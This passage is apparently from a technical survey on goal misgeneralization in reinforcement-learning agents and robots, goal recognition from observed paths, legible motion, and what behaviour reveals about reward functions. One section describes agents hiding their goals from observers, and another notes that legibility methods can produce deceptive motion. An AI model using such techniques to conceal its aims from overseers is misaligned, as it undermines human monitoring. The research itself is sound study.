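Researchers are working on better estimates of regret, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead picks levels that the agent solves only some of the time, which avoids estimating regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this kind of rule against goal misgeneralization. The rule could miss a maze where the mouse always goes to the corner and so fails every time.

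Regret-based training also assumes that the true reward is available in the rare levels. If the designer's reward function is wrong there, it will teach the wrong behaviour more thoroughly. In Lavaland, for instance, the designer had never thought of lava, so training on more maps with lava would not have taught the robot to avoid it.

### Reaching the coin by accident

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used the game *CoinRun* to study the harder case, where the agent gets no reward information in levels that distinguish the two goals. They first trained a standard agent on levels with the coin at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them.

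The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but this doesn't show that it was usually trying to reach the coin. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right, without using any input from the screen, got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

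A success rate is therefore weak evidence of an agent's goal unless it is compared with the rate for an agent that ignores that goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made this comparison by giving an agent a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of the mazes, just because the object was in the way. An agent that cares only about the line will reach the line first about 80% of the time, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline for CoinRun. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small effect on their behavior.

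ACE, a method from Armstrong and colleagues, produces a list of possible goals, which ordinary training does not. Their agent recorded the start of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin.

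| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the right one | 71.70% |

The person only had to choose between two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the reward functions scored highly. However, the last agent also practised with the chosen reward function on levels with randomly placed coins, and the standard agent did not, so some of the improvement may come from that practice. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

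### Goals left over from earlier training

Robots often go through several stages of training, and each stage can affect what they learn from the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

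The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, using three quarters of the pairs. In 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often than the other.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had seen colour matter more than shape with the yellow gem, so results about which features a network picks up may not carry over to a different network or set of images.

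Agents also retained earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross learned to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain both results with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises that sum to a fixed target and then stops. For example, the target might be 10, with each increase split equally between colour and shape.

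| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, red is already worth 5 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only 5 more, and red gets half of that. In the actual model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The model used only an agent's training history to predict which object the agent would choose more often, and it was right for 88% of the pairs with a clear preference. A version that used only the last stage was right for 77%. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered the model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so order had a small effect overall, though it mattered a lot in some cases.

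Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the large number of similar training histories partly makes up for this. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preference. The model may therefore predict the typical behavior for a training history better than the behavior of a particular robot.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

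Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn mainly from demonstrations, so the ambiguity lies in the demonstrations rather than in a reward. If every demonstration in one kitchen shows the cup being picked up, a robot can copy them all without using the instruction.

*APT* (2026) proves that ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable training loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. If the instruction is "pick up the cup" in 98% of the demonstrations from one kitchen and "pick up the plate" in the other 2%, that uncertainty is −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02, or only about 0.1. The argument resembles the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, with rare instructions in place of rare levels.

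Tests show that current systems have this problem. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to ask for a different visible object. In simulation and on real robots, all the models tested mostly picked up the object paired with that scene in training. The networks still contained information about the requested object, much as the maze network tracked cheese that the mouse ignored. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a different shortcut, in which the instruction triggers a movement or a reach toward a location familiar from training. For example, a robot might reach for the place where the cup used to be.

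Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) warn in *PerturBot* that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise a robot's success rate without removing its shortcuts. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), extra data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation, which in the kitchen would mean more requests for the plate.

Removing data can work too. In an experiment from *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was lying on top. Horizontal pulls were associated with a white background in the demonstrations, so in front of a white background the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the top book fall. The researchers' method traced this behavior to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After they rebalanced the data to reduce the influence of those demonstrations, the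 robot's success rate rose from 44% to 84%.

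## What a route reveals about the destination

Someone who wants to know which goal a trained robot has learned often has only its movements to go on, as does a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot. Goal recognition means inferring which of several candidate goals an agent is heading for from part of its path. It is hardest when a planner can best tolerate not knowing the goal. On the open grid with possible destinations at (4,6) and (−4,6), a robot can take six steps up from (0,0) without lengthening the trip to either. Because those steps fit a shortest path to both destinations, an observer who sees them can't tell where the robot is heading.

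### Counting the extra steps

Many systems compare an agent's actions with a library of stored plans, but a city has too many possible routes to list. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner proposed using a planner instead. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the best path that includes the observed steps and compares it with the best path to that goal without this requirement. The difference is how much worse than necessary the agent's route would be if it were heading there, and the larger the difference, the less likely the goal.

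Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, apply this to path planning. If s is the start, O the observed steps and g a candidate goal, the cost difference is

d(g) = cost of the best path from s to g through O − cost of the best path from s to g.

Suppose both destinations on the grid are equally likely at first, and the observer gives each a weight of exp(−d).

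| Steps observed from (0,0) | Extra steps if the goal is (4,6) | Extra steps if the goal is (−4,6) | Probability of (4,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six up | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Six up, one right | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Six up, two right | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Six up, one right, one left | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The exact percentages depend on the formula. Masters and Sardina divide exp(−d) by 1 + exp(−d) before scaling the results to add up to 1, which gives 81% instead of 88% after the first step right. Both formulas rank the goals in the same order.

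Ramírez and Geffner's first version kept only the goals with a cost difference of zero. If a robot began with one step down, it would be off every shortest route, so that version would rule out both destinations. Their 2010 version gave probabilities, but it compared the best path through the observed steps with the best path that avoided at least one of them, which is slow to compute. Masters and Sardina prove that replacing the second path with the best path overall gives the same answer unless every best path to a goal includes the observed steps. The replacement more than halves the computing time.

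The ranking of the goals provably depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. The distance already travelled is the same whichever goal is right, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. In an airport, a guard who knows which door a passenger came in by and where the passenger is now can rank the gates without knowing the passenger's route between the two. The disadvantage is that the guard would rank the gates the same way for a passenger who walked straight towards one gate as for a passenger who zigzagged past several others between the same two points.

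The same reasoning gives a radius around each goal within which that goal is always the most likely. For each rival goal, the observer adds the distance between the two goals to the goal's distance from the start, subtracts the rival's distance from the start, and halves the result. The smallest of these values is the radius. For (4,6), the radius is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4, so a robot fewer than four steps from (4,6) is probably going there. A goal can also be the most likely one when the robot is outside its radius, as (4,6) is when the robot is at (1,0), nine steps away.

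The radius can be zero. If the robot starts at (4,0), a shortest route to (−4,6) can pass through (4,6), so a robot at (4,6) may still be on its way to (−4,6).

All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's costs. If a robot goes round a lawn and the observer doesn't know that it avoids grass, the detour can look like evidence for a different destination.

### How long a destination can stay hidden

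Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced worst-case distinctiveness, a measure of how far an agent can travel before its route must reveal its goal. In *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024) define it as the length of the longest opening sequence of steps that belongs to a best plan for each of two goals, taking the maximum over all pairs of goals. On the grid it is 6, because the first step left or right is wasted for one of the destinations.

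With two goals, worst-case distinctiveness is also the number of steps a robot can take before it has to know its destination to avoid a longer trip. This is because an opening sequence of steps belongs to a best plan for both goals exactly when it adds nothing to the trip to either. With more goals, the two numbers can differ. If (0,−6) were a third possible destination, worst-case distinctiveness would still be 6, since (4,6) and (−4,6) share six steps. But for a robot that didn't know which of the three was right, any first step would lengthen the trip to at least one of them.

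Goal recognition design changes the environment so that an agent's actions reveal its goal sooner. In an example from Pozanco and colleagues, an agent on a small grid can take four steps without revealing which of two corners it is heading for, and removing one available move reduces this to zero. Blocking the move from (0,0) to (0,1) has the same effect here, because the robot then has to start with a step left or right, which reveals its destination. Both destinations are still ten steps away.

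This change doesn't lengthen the trip for a robot that knows its destination, but one that doesn't has no free steps left and has to guess a side. A wrong guess adds two steps, so that robot's trip now takes at least 11 steps on average.

The change also fails against an agent that takes a slightly longer route. The agent can step right, up and left to get round the blocked move, then go straight up to (0,6). That takes eight steps and leaves four to either destination, so an agent that accepts a 12-step trip can hide its goal for eight steps, just as it could without the change.

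Pozanco and colleagues handle such agents by including every plan whose cost is within a chosen factor of the best. Their method lists these plans, then considers removing only the moves that appear in them, which makes it orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. It can also protect privacy. In their example grid, removing four moves guarantees that the agent's first four steps don't reveal its goal.

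Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, designed maps for people, who don't always take the shortest path. They first had 200 online workers steer to a goal on random 6-by-6 grids. A model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of the moves in the test data, and a neural network trained on other workers' moves predicted 84%. Some of the first model's errors may have been moves along another shortest path.

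To redesign a map quickly, they trained another network to estimate worst-case distinctiveness from the layout. Their algorithm then repeatedly made the change that looked best according to the network's gradient. On 6-by-6 grids this took about 0.2 seconds, while trying every combination of changes took about 2 seconds. On 13-by-13 grids, trying every combination took more than an hour for a single map.

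A second group of 200 workers navigated 30 maps. Each worker saw one of four versions: the original maps, maps changed by a simpler search, maps designed for people who take shortest paths, or maps designed for people who behave like the trained network. The researchers paired workers who had different goals on the same map and counted the moves they shared. The last version generally led to the fewest shared moves, with none in at least a quarter of the comparisons.

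A program that inferred workers' goals from the first part of their paths also did best on these maps. This result is weaker evidence, because the program used the same model of human behaviour as the map designer. The designers could also make up to 20 changes to each map. If these maps had 36 cells, like those in the first study, 20 changes could alter more than half the cells, and few building managers would allow that many.

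### People with regular habits

People can also mislead an observer who only counts extra steps, even when they take a shortest path. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) describe someone who walks either to a grocery store in the northeast or to work in the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally fast, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. Setting off to the east adds no steps to either trip, but someone who knew their habits would conclude they were going to work.

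GRAIL learns such habits from examples. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy to imitate how the agent has moved towards that goal before. Given part of a new path, it picks the goal whose policy best predicts the observed actions. Elhadad and colleagues tested three versions on a 9-by-9 grid against a baseline that learned by trial and error how to reach each goal efficiently. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

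| Simulated behaviour | Candidate goals | Share of the path seen | Baseline | GRAIL versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.92 |
| Needless turns on the way | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.80 |
| Needless turns on the way | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| A fixed preference between equally short routes | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.00 |

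The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated agent always went north first to reach one goal and east first to reach the other. Anyone who knew this habit could identify the goal from the first move. The baseline also did worse than it should have. Going north lengthens the trip to the southern goal, so an exact calculation of cost differences would have identified the goal after every northward start. With guesses on the eastward starts, the baseline would have been right about three times in four overall.

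The habits in these tests were synthetic, and real people's habits are probably less regular. GRAIL also needs examples for every candidate goal, so it can't recognize a trip to a place that isn't on its list.

### Hiding the goal on purpose

An agent may want to keep its destination secret for as long as possible. *Topology of Privacy* (Erdmann, 2017) studies how long it can do this on a graph of states connected by actions whose outcomes may be uncertain. A graph is fully controllable if the agent can get from any state to any other despite this uncertainty. Erdmann proves that in a fully controllable graph with n ≥ 2 states, every goal has a strategy that the agent can reveal one action at a time without giving away the goal until it has revealed at least n − 1 actions.

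A strategy here gives an action for every state except the goal. Suppose three rooms are connected by one-way doors, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. An agent that wants to end up in C needs two rules, "from A, go to B" and "from B, go to C". If it reveals only the first rule, an observer can rule out A as the goal, because the agent wouldn't leave its goal, but the goal could still be B or C. The observer needs both rules to identify the goal, which is n − 1 rules for n = 3 rooms.

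The general proof relies on finding loops like this one. In a fully controllable graph, every state has at least one action that is certain to lead to it, or the equivalent with random outcomes. Otherwise, bad luck could keep the agent out of that state forever. Tracing these actions backwards eventually produces a loop. If the loop includes every state, the agent can use it as in the three rooms. If not, the proof treats the loop as a single state and repeats the argument on the smaller graph.

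The theorem lets the agent choose its strategy, and some strategies reveal the goal sooner than others. In one of Erdmann's four-state examples, two strategies lead to the same goal. With one, the agent can reveal two actions and the goal stays ambiguous until the third. With the other, an observer who has seen two well-chosen actions knows that the agent may stop at the goal state and can wait for it there.

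The agent must also control the order in which it reveals its actions. *Deception, Delay, and Detection of Strategies* (Erdmann, 2019) gives the example of a bus that travels from a hotel island to a palace island, possibly via a left island and a right island. Suppose a tourist mentions crossing from the hotel to the left island and from the right island to the palace. A listener can work out that the bus also crossed from left to right. If the tourist had instead described the first two crossings in order, from the hotel to the left island and then to the right island, the listener wouldn't have known whether the bus went straight to the palace or back to the left island first.

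A robot under observation has little control over the order in which it reveals its actions. The ten cells of the campus map form a loop, so by the theorem a robot can keep its goal ambiguous until it has revealed nine actions. But if it starts in the bottom-left cell and follows the loop to the entrance at the bottom right, it arrives after four moves. If it stops there, the observer knows its goal. Erdmann suggests that such a robot may have to keep moving after it arrives.

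Hiding can also make the trip much longer, because the theorem doesn't require short routes. If the robot's goal is the cell directly above its starting point, following the loop takes nine moves instead of one. Worst-case distinctiveness is usually smaller because it covers only best paths and a short list of possible goals.

### Three robots on the same path

Suppose three robots each take six steps up from (0,0). The first knows that its destination is (−4,6), the second knows that it is (4,6), and the third doesn't yet know which of the two it is. For all three, the six steps are part of a best plan. A method that considers only the two destinations gives each destination a probability of 50% in all three cases. That figure describes the observer's uncertainty, which the robot may not share.

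An observer could add "the robot doesn't know" to the list of possibilities and give each of the three a probability of one third. The observer's conclusion then depends on how it assumes robots choose between equally good routes. A robot that knows its destination and picks one of the 210 shortest routes at random will rarely start with six steps up, so those steps make it 99% likely that the robot doesn't know. If robots that know their destination always drive straight up before turning, the probability stays at one third. The observer can't tell from the route lengths which assumption is right, because all 210 routes are equally long.

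The next step may not reveal when the robot learned its destination either. A robot that turns right at (0,6) may have known the destination from the start or received it just before turning.

Blocking the first move up makes the observer's mistake worse. The third robot now has to step left or right and has no reason to prefer either. If it steps right, an observer who assumes that it knows its destination becomes 88% confident that it is heading for (4,6).

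An observer can tell whether a robot knows its destination only when that knowledge changes what the robot should do. The screen at (0,−1), which displays the destination, creates such a situation. A robot that already knows where to go has no reason to visit the screen, so one that does visit probably doesn't know. But skipping the screen doesn't show that a robot knows its destination, because a robot that uses hindsight optimization never goes there, even when it needs the information.

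### Moving so that people can tell

A robot that knows its destination can choose a path that makes the destination obvious to an observer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. A hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects moves predictably, but people can tell sooner which object it is reaching for if it first swings away from the other one.

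On the grid, a robot can move legibly without lengthening its trip. A robot bound for (4,6) can take its four steps right first and still arrive in ten. If every robot that knew its destination did this, starting with six steps up would show that a robot didn't know its destination yet.

A robot that can drive in any direction has to travel further to be more legible. Its shortest path to (4,6) is a straight line of 7.2 units, which already leads away from (−4,6). It can make its goal clearer by first driving towards a point further to the right. The table gives the probability that an observer assigns to (4,6) after the robot has driven two units, using the same exp(−d) weights.

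| Path to (4,6) | Length | Extra distance | Probability of (4,6) after two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7.2 | 0 | 82% |
| By way of (3,3) | 7.4 | 3% | 86% |
| By way of (4,2) | 8.5 | 17% | 90% |
| By way of (4,0) | 10.0 | 39% | 90% |

A slight bend in the route gives about half of the possible improvement in clarity for 3% more distance, while the widest detour adds a lot of distance and almost no clarity.

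Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, plan such paths with a similar model of the observer, in which costlier paths are exponentially less probable. Like the ranking of airport gates, this model assumes that the robot is heading for one of the listed goals. The path already travelled counts equally for every goal, so even an absurd detour doesn't make the modelled observer doubt that assumption. A real person might think the robot is broken or going somewhere else.

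*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how far the path can depart from what people expect. In its user studies, paths within this limit made the goal significantly clearer to people who were new to the robot. Paths beyond it confused them and made them significantly less confident about what the robot was trying to do. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also tests legible and predictable motion in a task that people and a robot did together, and reports better performance and more trust. The same mathematics can produce deceptive motion by making the wrong goal look likely.

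### Watching only the people in the way

A robot that moves among people also has to infer their destinations, but it doesn't need to know all of them. Suppose a route through a corridor takes 10 steps and a detour takes 14. A person ahead in the corridor is equally likely to turn off into an office or to keep coming. If the person keeps coming, the robot has to back out, and its trip takes 20 steps in total. Entering the corridor straight away therefore takes 15 steps on average, which is worse than the detour. If the robot can wait one step to see which way the person goes before choosing a route, its trip takes 13 steps on average.

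If the detour took only 11 steps, waiting would average 11.5, so the robot should take the detour without waiting to find out where the person is going. A second person, who won't cross either route, doesn't affect the choice wherever they are heading.

In *Planning with Approximate Preferences and its Application to Disambiguating Human Intentions in Navigation*, Neuman and Likhachev (2013) present a planner that keeps several hypotheses about each person's path and can take actions to find out which one is right. It takes these actions only when necessary, and it guarantees that the expected cost of its plan is within a set bound of the best possible. It also scales well with the number of people. They tested it in simulation and on two physical robots.

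The planner extends an algorithm from *Probabilistic Planning with Clear Preferences on Missing Information* (Likhachev and Stentz, 2009), which was designed for cases where the robot knows in advance how it would prefer each unknown to turn out. For instance, a robot that doesn't know whether a door is open always prefers it to be open. Knowing these preferences lets the algorithm replace one large search with a series of small, fast ones. People's movements don't always allow such a clear preference, since someone who turns left may clear one corridor and block another. Neuman and Likhachev therefore require the preferences to hold only approximately.

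## What behaviour reveals about the reward function

An observer who knows where a robot is heading may still want to know why it goes one way and not another. On the two-route map, the short route crosses two cells of grass and the long route crosses none. Someone who sees the robot take the short route might try to infer g, the penalty for grass in its reward function. Two premises limit what the route can reveal:

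1. A planner's behaviour depends on the reward function only through the plan it yields.
2. An observer sees only the behaviour.

An observer therefore can't tell apart two reward functions that yield the same plan. The short route is a best route whenever g is at most 3, so an observer who sees the robot take it learns only that g is at most 3. Robots with g at 0 and g at 2.9, for example, drive over the same cells.

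Every value of g below 3 leads to the short route, so the planner doesn't need the exact value if it is in that range. For the same reason, an observer who sees the robot take the short route can't work out which of those values it uses. Behaviour therefore reveals less about g when the planner can tolerate more uncertainty about it.

Either premise can fail. An observer who can inspect a robot's software has evidence beyond its behaviour, and Mini and colleagues learned more about the maze-solving mouse by examining its network. An agent that makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake also reveals more than its best plan.

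### The same theorem for planner and observer

Skalse and colleagues prove an exact version of this argument for any MDP. They consider an optimal policy that takes every best action at least some of the time, and work out which other reward functions have the same best actions. A reward function R₂ has them exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state s such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

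for every action a, with equality for the original best actions and no others.

Ψ(s) is the value of state s under R₂. One can construct such a reward function by choosing any values for the states, giving the best actions rewards that achieve those values exactly, and giving all other actions rewards too low to achieve them. Suppose the robot chooses between the two routes at a fork, and both lead to a goal with value 0. If the short route is best, its reward could be −8 and the long route's −10. Rewards of 50 and 49, or −8 and −1,000,000, would lead to the same choice.

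The theorem gives the full set of reward functions that a planner could use in place of the true one and still find the best policies. Someone with unlimited observations of a perfect planner could narrow down the true reward function only to this set.

The condition that the agent takes every best action matters when routes tie. If g is 3 and the robot sometimes takes each route, the observer can infer g exactly. If the robot always takes the short route and the observer doesn't know how it breaks ties, g could be 3 or anything lower. An observer who planned as if g were 3 might take the long route, which would lose 6 if g were 0.

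### Moving rewards along a route

Some of this ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which moves rewards from one part of a trip to another. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with zero for states that end the trip, and changes the reward for each step to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

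Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states, which could be a depot, a charging station and an office. A robot at the depot can go straight to the office or stop at the station on the way. Suppose the direct trip earns a reward of 5 and the discount γ is 0.9. The table shows three reward functions that differ only in the potential of the station.

| Potential of the station | Reward from depot to station | Reward from station to office | Value of the trip by way of the station |
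|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 100 | 90 | −90 | 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9 |
| −1,000 | −900 | 1,010 | −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9 |

The robot stops at the station under all three reward functions, so someone watching it can't tell whether its reward function favours reaching the station, as in the second row, or leaving it, as in the third.

The same cancellation happens on longer trips. A step into a state adds γ times that state's potential, and the next step subtracts the potential itself. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting multiplies it by a further γ and the two cancel. Only −Φ for the starting state remains, and it is the same for every trip from there.

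### What an agent's mistakes reveal

A Boltzmann-rational agent's driving errors, like its errors in comparisons, show how much its options differ in value. On the two-route map, the short route's cost is 6 − 2g lower than the long route's. With β = 1, the agent takes the short route 98% of the time if g is 1, 88% if g is 2, and 50% if g is 3. An observer who knows β and sees enough trips can therefore work out g. A perfect planner would take the short route every time whether g was 1 or 2, so an observer couldn't tell those two values apart.

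Skalse and colleagues prove that the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent leave only two kinds of ambiguity about its reward function. One is potential shaping, which changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the agent's preferences among them stay the same. The other is any change to the rewards for reaching different states that keeps each action's average reward the same. Neither affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer watched the agent, so the observer can recover the whole ranking. The same result holds for maximum causal entropy agents, which maximize their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

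### Places the robot never goes

These results assume that the observer knows the agent's policy in every state. In practice the observer sees only the agent's trips, and a perfect planner's trips may never pass through some states.

Suppose a robot drives past a courtyard, and going in and out would take two extra moves, each penalised by 1. If a perfect planner stays out, the reward inside is at most 2, unless the reward function also penalises going through the door. The reward could be 1.9 or minus a million, or even 1,000 if the door penalty were at least 998. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, rewards in unvisited states can vary enormously as long as leaving the usual route doesn't become worthwhile.

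A Boltzmann-rational robot would sometimes enter the courtyard by mistake, and with unlimited data an observer could infer the reward from how often it did. But the amount of data needed can be impractically large. If entering lowers the robot's total reward by 4 and β is 1, the robot enters on about 1.8% of its trips. If entering lowers it by 20, the robot enters about once in 500 million trips. The observer therefore learns least about the largest penalties, which may be the ones it most wants to know.

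### Using the inferred reward somewhere else

Often nobody needs to identify the reward, because the ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to imitate an expert in an unchanged environment. If a second robot has to make the same trip on the same map, any value of g below 3 gives it the right route. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish imitation from attempts to find out what someone wants.

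This ambiguity can stop being harmless as soon as the effects of actions change. On the slope described earlier, a robot slid left or right with equal probability until rain shifted the odds to 51% left and 49% right. Skalse and colleagues prove a transfer theorem that covers such changes. If we pick any average reward for each state-action pair whose odds changed, some reward function will give exactly those averages in the new environment and still fit the old behaviour perfectly.

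The proof comes down to two equations with two unknowns. Let x be the reward for sliding left and y the reward for sliding right, with an average of 5 on dry ground. To make the action worth −1,000 in the rain, we need

0.5x + 0.5y = 5 and 0.51x + 0.49y = −1,000,

which gives x = −50,245 and y = 50,255. Behaviour on dry ground can't rule out these rewards. Since the two sets of odds are different, the equations have a solution whatever number replaces −1,000.

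When the odds change more, the rewards don't have to be extreme. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where a robot that tries to move right is equally likely to end up one cell to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way, and the edges of the grid wrap round. The following two reward functions fit their description.

| Where the robot lands | First reward function | Second reward function |
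|---|---|---|
| Straight to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight to the left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both functions, moving left earns −1, and moving up or down earns 0. If the floor dries and every move goes where the robot intends, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left, so a robot that had learned the wrong function would go in the wrong direction.

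Changing the discount factor can cause a similar problem. At γ = 0.89, the trip via the charging station in the depot example is worth 8.9 under the first reward function and 9.9 under the second, but −1.1 under the third. The direct trip is still worth 5, so under the third function the robot now goes straight to the office.

### How far the transfer problem depends on the kind of reward

Like the earlier result about the slope, the transfer theorem requires rewards that depend on where the robot lands. Skalse and colleagues point out that someone describing a task can usually rule out such rewards without limiting what they can describe, because they can add extra states to represent whatever the restriction leaves out. An observer may not be able to see those states, so for an observer the restriction is a real assumption about the agent.

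Even under this assumption, potential shaping can depend on the odds of where the robot lands. Suppose there is no discounting, the reward for the slide rises by 500, and the reward for every action from the left-hand cell falls by 1,000. Neither changed reward depends on where the action takes the robot. On dry ground, the slide takes the robot to the left-hand cell half the time, so the two changes cancel. In the rain, it does so 51% of the time, so the slide is worth 10 less.

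Narrower assumptions about the reward function can reduce the ambiguity more. Skalse and Abate note that if a reward function can reward only a single transition, no two candidates differ by potential shaping. A delivery robot that earns its whole reward on the final step into the office would fit this assumption. But the observer has to be right that the true reward has this form.

These theorems also describe the worst case. They show that a misleading reward function fits the evidence, but not that a learning algorithm would choose it. Skalse and Abate suggest that the inferred reward may be close to the true one with high probability if true rewards are usually simple and the algorithm prefers simple ones. How often that happens depends on the rewards people and robots actually have, which the theorems can't determine.

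### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer can learn more by watching the same agent on different maps. Suppose g is 1.5. On the original two-route map, the robot takes the short route, so g is at most 3. When a fallen tree blocks that route, the robot takes the middle route, which costs 8 + g, instead of the long route, which costs 10, so g is at most 2. Once the tree is gone and the new gate has cut the long route's cost to 6, the robot takes the long route through the gate, so g is at least 1. From these three trips, the observer can infer that g is between 1 and 2.

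An observer who can design the maps can narrow down g much faster. By changing how many dirt cells a grass crossing saves, the observer can test whether g is above any chosen number. If g is known only to lie between 0 and 10, ten maps that each halve the range narrow it to a width of about 0.01.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes ambiguity that no change of environment could resolve, such as the scale of the rewards, from "experimental" ambiguity, which could be resolved by observing behaviour in a different environment. It proves that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities can eliminate experimental ambiguity with a number of environments that grows only logarithmically. If only a fixed collection of environments is available, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy.

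Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a known reward for each task to the hidden one. A driver, for example, might always care about pedestrians but only sometimes need to parallel park. In each state, their method lets the person either stay there or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. If the person stays, the hidden reward plus the known one must be at least zero. The observer then adjusts the known reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible hidden rewards in every state at once. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

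Because the task rewards are in known units, this method also recovers the scale of the hidden rewards. Adding the same constant to every state's reward is the only change that leaves behaviour the same in every task.

Usually an observer can't choose the tasks so freely. Amin and colleagues therefore consider a robot that faces whatever tasks come up and proposes a policy for each. It receives a demonstration only when it makes a mistake, meaning that its policy is worse than the best by more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the reward functions still possible and plans with the one at its centre. Each demonstration rules out the half of the ellipsoid that disagrees with the person's choice, and the robot fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. If the reward function has d unknown numbers, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε). Progress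 can be slow, since each mistake is guaranteed to shrink the ellipsoid's volume by only about 4% when d is 10.

The robot may never identify the full reward function in this setting. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough for the robot to perform it well, and the rest of the reward function stays unknown. The limit on mistakes still holds, because when a task is unfamiliar, the robot either already knows enough to do it or is corrected and learns something.

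Both papers assume that the person acts optimally, that the hidden reward is the same in every environment, and that it depends only on the state. The transfer theorem relies on rewards that depend on more than the state, so these results don't contradict it. But varying the environment can help identify those rewards too. If an observer could measure that the slide is worth 5 on dry ground and 7 in the rain, the two equations would give rewards of 105 and −95.

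### A wrong model of how the agent plans

We have assumed so far that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. If the observer's model of this process is wrong, the observer may rule out the true reward function and settle on a false one.

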